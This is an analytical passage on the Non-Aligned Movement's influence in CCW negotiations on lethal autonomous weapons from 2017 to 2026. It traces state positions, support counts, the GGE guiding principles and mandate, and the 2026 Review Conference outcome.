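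Five of the draft's eight sponsors (Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines and Sierra Leone) belong to the Movement. The Movement's own paper does not mention the draft. The Movement may have written that paper before the sponsors presented the draft in July, but it did not mention the draft in November either. It kept to its general demand for a treaty, and members that wanted a particular text worked with states outside the Movement.

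### Is it too early for a treaty?

In August 2018 five states (Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States) blocked everything except further discussion, calling concrete action "premature". They also wanted the CCW to explore the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. This is their more serious argument, since an early ban might stop engineers from ever building a weapon that would have spared civilians.

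In 2017, Panama argued that states should ban these weapons before their development created powerful interests that would resist control. Acheson added that waiting until armies deploy a weapon would defeat the purpose of a preventive treaty. Acheson also pointed out that opponents had called the bans on landmines and cluster munitions premature. The comparison is limited, because states banned both weapons after long experience of the harm they did.

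The CCW's own ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent. Pytlak (2018) reports in *Choices* that some states cited it in April 2018. States adopted the ban in 1995, before blinding lasers were in wide use. Algeria noted that the ban had not harmed the civilian laser industry, and expected that a ban on autonomous weapons would not harm civilian robotics and AI either.

Other objections concerned the definition. Israel thought it was too early to define autonomous weapons, and Britain thought it was too early to ban them without a definition. Acheson called this a catch-22, and under a consensus rule the two positions together rule out a treaty. Peru replied that the matter wasn't that complicated. Egypt recalled that states had begun to address blinding lasers without first agreeing on a definition.

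Egypt is right that states can write a definition while they negotiate. But blinding lasers were easier to define, because the protocol could define them by their purpose, causing permanent blindness, without covering rangefinders or laser-guided bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature of many weapons that armies already value. Russia said so fairly openly in 2017. It opposed any definition based on targeting because machines already did this better than people, and it was not sure it wanted to give the task back to people. More years of technical discussion would not remove this objection, since Russia understood the proposed definition well enough and disliked what it covered.

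In paragraph 8, the group says that it is "essential first" to identify what makes a weapon LAWS. This helps its opponents somewhat, because it sounds much like the British position. But the group also lists definitions among the elements of the new mandate, so it presumably wants states to settle them as part of the work on a treaty.

The United States and Russia also held that existing law was enough. In 2018 Acheson summed up their position as "apply and comply", meaning that states should agree that the law covers autonomous weapons and then obey it. Ayman Sorour, of the non-governmental organisation Protection, replied that some of the governments saying this had violated the law in recent conflicts such as those in Syria and Yemen. That is a good reason to distrust their assurances, but a government that breaks the existing rules could break a new treaty too. Sorour's point therefore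 supports the compliance measures in Protocol VI more than it supports the group's general call for new law.

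## How far did the papers change the debate?

The Non-Aligned Movement had its clearest effect during its first week in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). When the session ended on 17 November 2017, campaigners announced that most states now wanted a binding treaty, which had not been the case when it opened that Monday. Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017) says this was "largely due to" the Movement's announcement.

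### A majority in a week

The attendance figures roughly support the campaigners' claim, though they wanted a treaty and had reason to present the week as a success. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed 84 countries at the next session, in April 2018. About 35 of them belonged to the Movement, and eight others (Argentina, Austria, Brazil, China, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Kazakhstan and Mexico) had asked for new law by that May. Together they make about 43, just over half.

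The group's announcement could turn a minority into a majority only if every member counts as a supporter. Even then the majority was thin, and because Austria and China came out for a ban only in April 2018, the November total may have been slightly under half. Acheson described the numbers more carefully at the time, saying that the vast majority of participating states wanted concrete action and that a majority of those states wanted a treaty.

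Brazil asked the GGE to record in its report that a clear majority supported a binding instrument, and complained that the draft conclusions left this out, along with the proposal for a political declaration. Russia called the draft well balanced and advised against picking it apart. Brazil's request was hard to meet because a consensus report can record a majority view only if the minority agrees to include it.

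The group also wanted the GGE to spend 2018 working out the elements of a treaty. China, Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea and the United States did not want to consider tangible outcomes yet, and the parties settled for another year of discussion. The new majority gave campaigners a better argument but did not change the GGE's next step.

### Thirty-two states or more than a hundred?

In May 2018 the campaign counted at least 32 states that wanted to negotiate new law. Two months later, Human Rights Watch (2018) put the number at more than 100. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign, so the gap came from what each count included rather than from different information.

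The campaign listed states that had individually asked for new law. It mentioned the statements of the Movement and the African Group separately, and invited members of both groups to confirm them as national positions. Human Rights Watch counted "more than 100 states, including those of the Non-Aligned Movement".

Only about half of the Movement's 120 members had joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so a total above 100 almost certainly includes many that had not. Counting them goes beyond the evidence, since the group demands a treaty on behalf of CCW parties. But 32 is probably too low as a measure of support, because a government that lets a group speak for it has at least accepted the text.

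Of the 32 states, 24 belonged to the Movement. The campaign's list of countries that had given their views on these weapons in a multilateral forum since 2013 includes 39 Movement members. It omits Uganda, which had also spoken, so the total is 40. Of those 40, 16 had spoken without clearly asking for new law, including Indonesia, Iran and Morocco. Another 80 members had not spoken for themselves. No member was among the dozen or so states the campaign listed as opponents. Most of the gap between the two counts therefore reflects silence rather than open disagreement.

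The dates also suggest that the papers persuaded few members. Fifteen had called for a ban before the GGE first met, starting with Pakistan in May 2013. Only four more (Iraq, Uganda, Djibouti and Colombia) did so between that first meeting and May 2018, and Iraq announced its position on the opening day, when the group had barely begun to speak. The group mostly extended a position its more active members already held to the quieter ones.

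### India and the members that speak for themselves

India's position is the hardest of any member's to classify. It had spoken about autonomous weapons since October 2013, yet in 2018 the campaign listed it as neither a supporter nor an opponent of new law. One reason may be that an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, was chairing the GGE.

India's later votes suggest doubts. In November 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against. All of these except Russia belong to the Movement. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views for a report, so voting against it did not mean opposing a treaty, and India has argued that the subject belongs in the CCW. Still, it is odd that a member of a group that calls a treaty urgent opposed a request for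 a report.

India nevertheless let the Non-Aligned Movement keep asking for a treaty. This carries little risk for India, because it can block any text it dislikes in the CCW.

Pakistan has been far more active in support. In March 2026, Pakistan, Russia, Austria, the United States and Brazil were the only countries that spoke ten or more times in the GGE, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. India, Cuba, Singapore, Colombia and Panama each spoke at least five times. Pakistan and these five are the only members of the Movement that the monitors named among the most active countries.

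The GGE's chair revised the draft after hearing detailed comments on it, so a delegation that objected to a particular phrase could get it changed. A paper that asked for a treaty in general terms gave the chair much less to use in revising the draft.

### What the GGE agreed to

Gill's summary of the April 2018 session of the GGE on LAWS shows how a consensus process can obscure a majority. He recorded that some delegations considered existing law sufficient, that others considered new binding provisions necessary, and that a political declaration had been proposed, but he did not name or count the supporters of any position. He gave the moratorium one sentence, which noted only that it had been suggested. A reader of the summary could not tell that dozens of states held one of these views and perhaps a dozen held another.

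In 2019 the GGE expanded its guiding principles to eleven, and the CCW parties endorsed them that November. The principle that accountability cannot pass to machines matches the group's position, but almost nobody opposed it. On control, states agreed only that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that weapons comply with the law, and that it can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could meet that standard mainly through careful design and testing, whereas in its 2022 paper the group demands direct control at all times. The principles mention international humanitarian law (IHL) but not human rights law, and Moyes complained about the omission. They also include a call for states to consider how the technology could help armies comply with IHL, as the United States had argued in 2018.

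The mandate moved further, from "possible measures" in December 2021 to elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" in November 2023. The parties had already asked the GGE in 2021 to take the CCW's existing protocols into account as examples (United Nations, 2022), so that reference can't have come from the Non-Aligned Movement's 2022 paper. But the 2023 change came a year after Venezuela's request on the movement's behalf.

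This was a step towards what the group wanted, but others were pushing in the same direction. Ten states had proposed opening negotiations, and eight had presented a complete draft protocol. In October 2023, a month before the decision, the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had appealed for a treaty by 2026. Nobody can isolate the effect of one working paper among these requests, but the group probably made it harder to dismiss the others as a small minority.

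The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed the United States and Russia to work on a draft without conceding that it would become a treaty. The parties also kept "other possible measures" in the mandate, so voluntary commitments remained possible. Robert in den Bosch, the chair from 2024, held to these limits. When the last session opened on 31 August 2026, he described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" than the mandate, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

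The rolling text, in den Bosch's draft, went through many rounds. The version of 5 June became the core of the draft final report in July. In den Bosch then circulated further suggestions on 11 August and held three consultations on them before the session. In the May 2025 version, the standard for control was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the American word "judgment" with "control", which the group and many others preferred, and "context-appropriate" makes clear that the same degree of control need not apply everywhere.

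Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told the same session that it had made progress on characterising the weapons, applying IHL, possible prohibitions and restrictions, other measures for compliance, and accountability. The Non-Aligned Movement had asked for most of these in 2022. It had also asked the GGE to consider arms races, regional security and the technology gap between rich and poor states, which Nakamitsu did not mention. Her short speech may not have covered everything, but the omission plausibly reflects a lack of progress, because CCW protocols regulate how armies use weapons and do little about who can afford them.

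The group's main requests fared as follows:

| What the group asked for | What states agreed by consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of a treaty, to be ready for work in 2018 | A mandate for elements of "an instrument" in 2023, and the elements themselves in September 2026 | Adopted late and in weaker form |
| A legally binding instrument | An instrument whose legal force remains open | Softened |
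| Both prohibitions and regulations | Work on both in the GGE | Adopted as a structure |
| Human accountability for what weapons do | The same point in the guiding principles | Adopted |
| Direct human control at all times | "Human-machine interaction" in the 2019 principles | Softened |
| Human rights law alongside IHL | No mention of it in the 2019 principles | Dropped there |
| A moratorium until a treaty exists | Nothing | Dropped, and absent from the group's own 2022 paper |
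| No voluntary measures as a substitute | "Other possible measures" in the 2023 mandate | Softened |
| Talks open to all parties | A GGE that every party can still attend | Kept |

The group did best where nearly everyone already agreed, or where it wanted to keep things as they were. In 2017 it insisted on an open forum, while France and Germany proposed a separate body of technical experts. Because decisions require consensus, a side that prefers the existing arrangement can keep it by withholding its agreement.

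### Who used the words first?

Similar wording is weak evidence of the papers' influence, because the group shared much of its vocabulary with others. Its 2022 paper places legal duties on those who "plan, decide upon, and carry out an attack". According to Human Rights Watch, the ICRC had used almost the same words in April 2018. Both probably drew on a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The British organisation Article 36 introduced another of the shared phrases, "meaningful human control", in 2013.

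Pakistan told the GGE in April 2018 that a general sense was developing among the parties that weapons must stay "under the direct control and supervision of humans at all times". The same wording appears in the Movement's papers, and it could have started with Pakistan and passed into the papers, or the other way round. It circulated among members of the Movement for at least four years, but states did not put it into the guiding principles.

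The Movement has a better claim to credit for the phrase "prohibitions and regulations", which it used in November 2017. Brazil wanted the same words in the GGE's report that week. The ICRC did not recommend its own combination of bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest until May 2021. But the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions", so delegates could easily have thought of combining the two without the Movement. The Movement's contribution was early support from many states for a treaty of this kind, when campaigners wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons.

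### From 42 states to 76

The most effective push of 2025 came from outside the Movement. In September, Brazil, which is an observer in the Movement but not a member, told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. The Movement's own call for early progress on the text came a month later, in New York, so it cannot have prompted the joint statement.

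The 42 countries' request differed slightly from the group's. They wanted to start negotiations, a word the group had avoided in its 2022 paper, but they asked for "an instrument" without insisting that it be legally binding. Leaving out that requirement probably helped the statement attract support. Automated Decision Research notes that some of the states behind the statement had not explicitly backed a binding treaty.

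Support then grew in three steps:

- By the end of 2025, 46 states had backed the text as a basis for negotiations. A working paper to the annual meeting of the parties carried 44 of their names.
- In March 2026, 26 more states joined them, in a session where the African Group also spoke in favour.
- In the final session, Brazil repeated the statement for 47 countries. Four of these were new, which brought the total to 76.

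Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128. The African Group is the clearest link to the Movement, since almost every African country is a member, and it probably supplied most of the new names in March. But the group had its own position. As early as April 2018 it wanted a ban on weapons outside human control, a more definite demand than the Movement's mixture of prohibitions and regulations. In 2026 it supported both a binding treaty and the chair's text, which it called "a sufficient foundation" for negotiations.

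The 76 states endorsed versions of the text from May 2025 to the start of the last session. The GGE kept negotiating for another week before it adopted the elements, so their support does not necessarily cover every word of the final report.

### The vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted for the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is one fewer than in 2023, so the large majority in the committee has not really grown. The vote is also a poor measure of support for a treaty, because a month later, halfway through the CCW's Review Conference, the same campaign counted only 98 states in favour of one in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

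Automated Decision Research had meanwhile counted 130 states with "general support" for a binding treaty. That is a running total since its monitoring began, so it need not match the number of states that speak at one conference. The figure of 98 is also not evidence that support has fallen since 2018, when Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 states, because the earlier count relied heavily on the Movement's bloc statement.

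Reuters also reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules at the Review Conference (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections over the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

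The parties gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. In December 2021, they had used the same verb for "possible measures", so the intended outcome of the talks has changed, but states have not agreed whether the instrument will be binding.

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can allow but regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). This is close to the division between prohibitions and regulations that the Movement demanded in 2017. Neither news agency mentioned the Movement, although short news stories often leave out such groups. The Movement could have influenced the outcome more directly, since the presidency had first been offered to its members.
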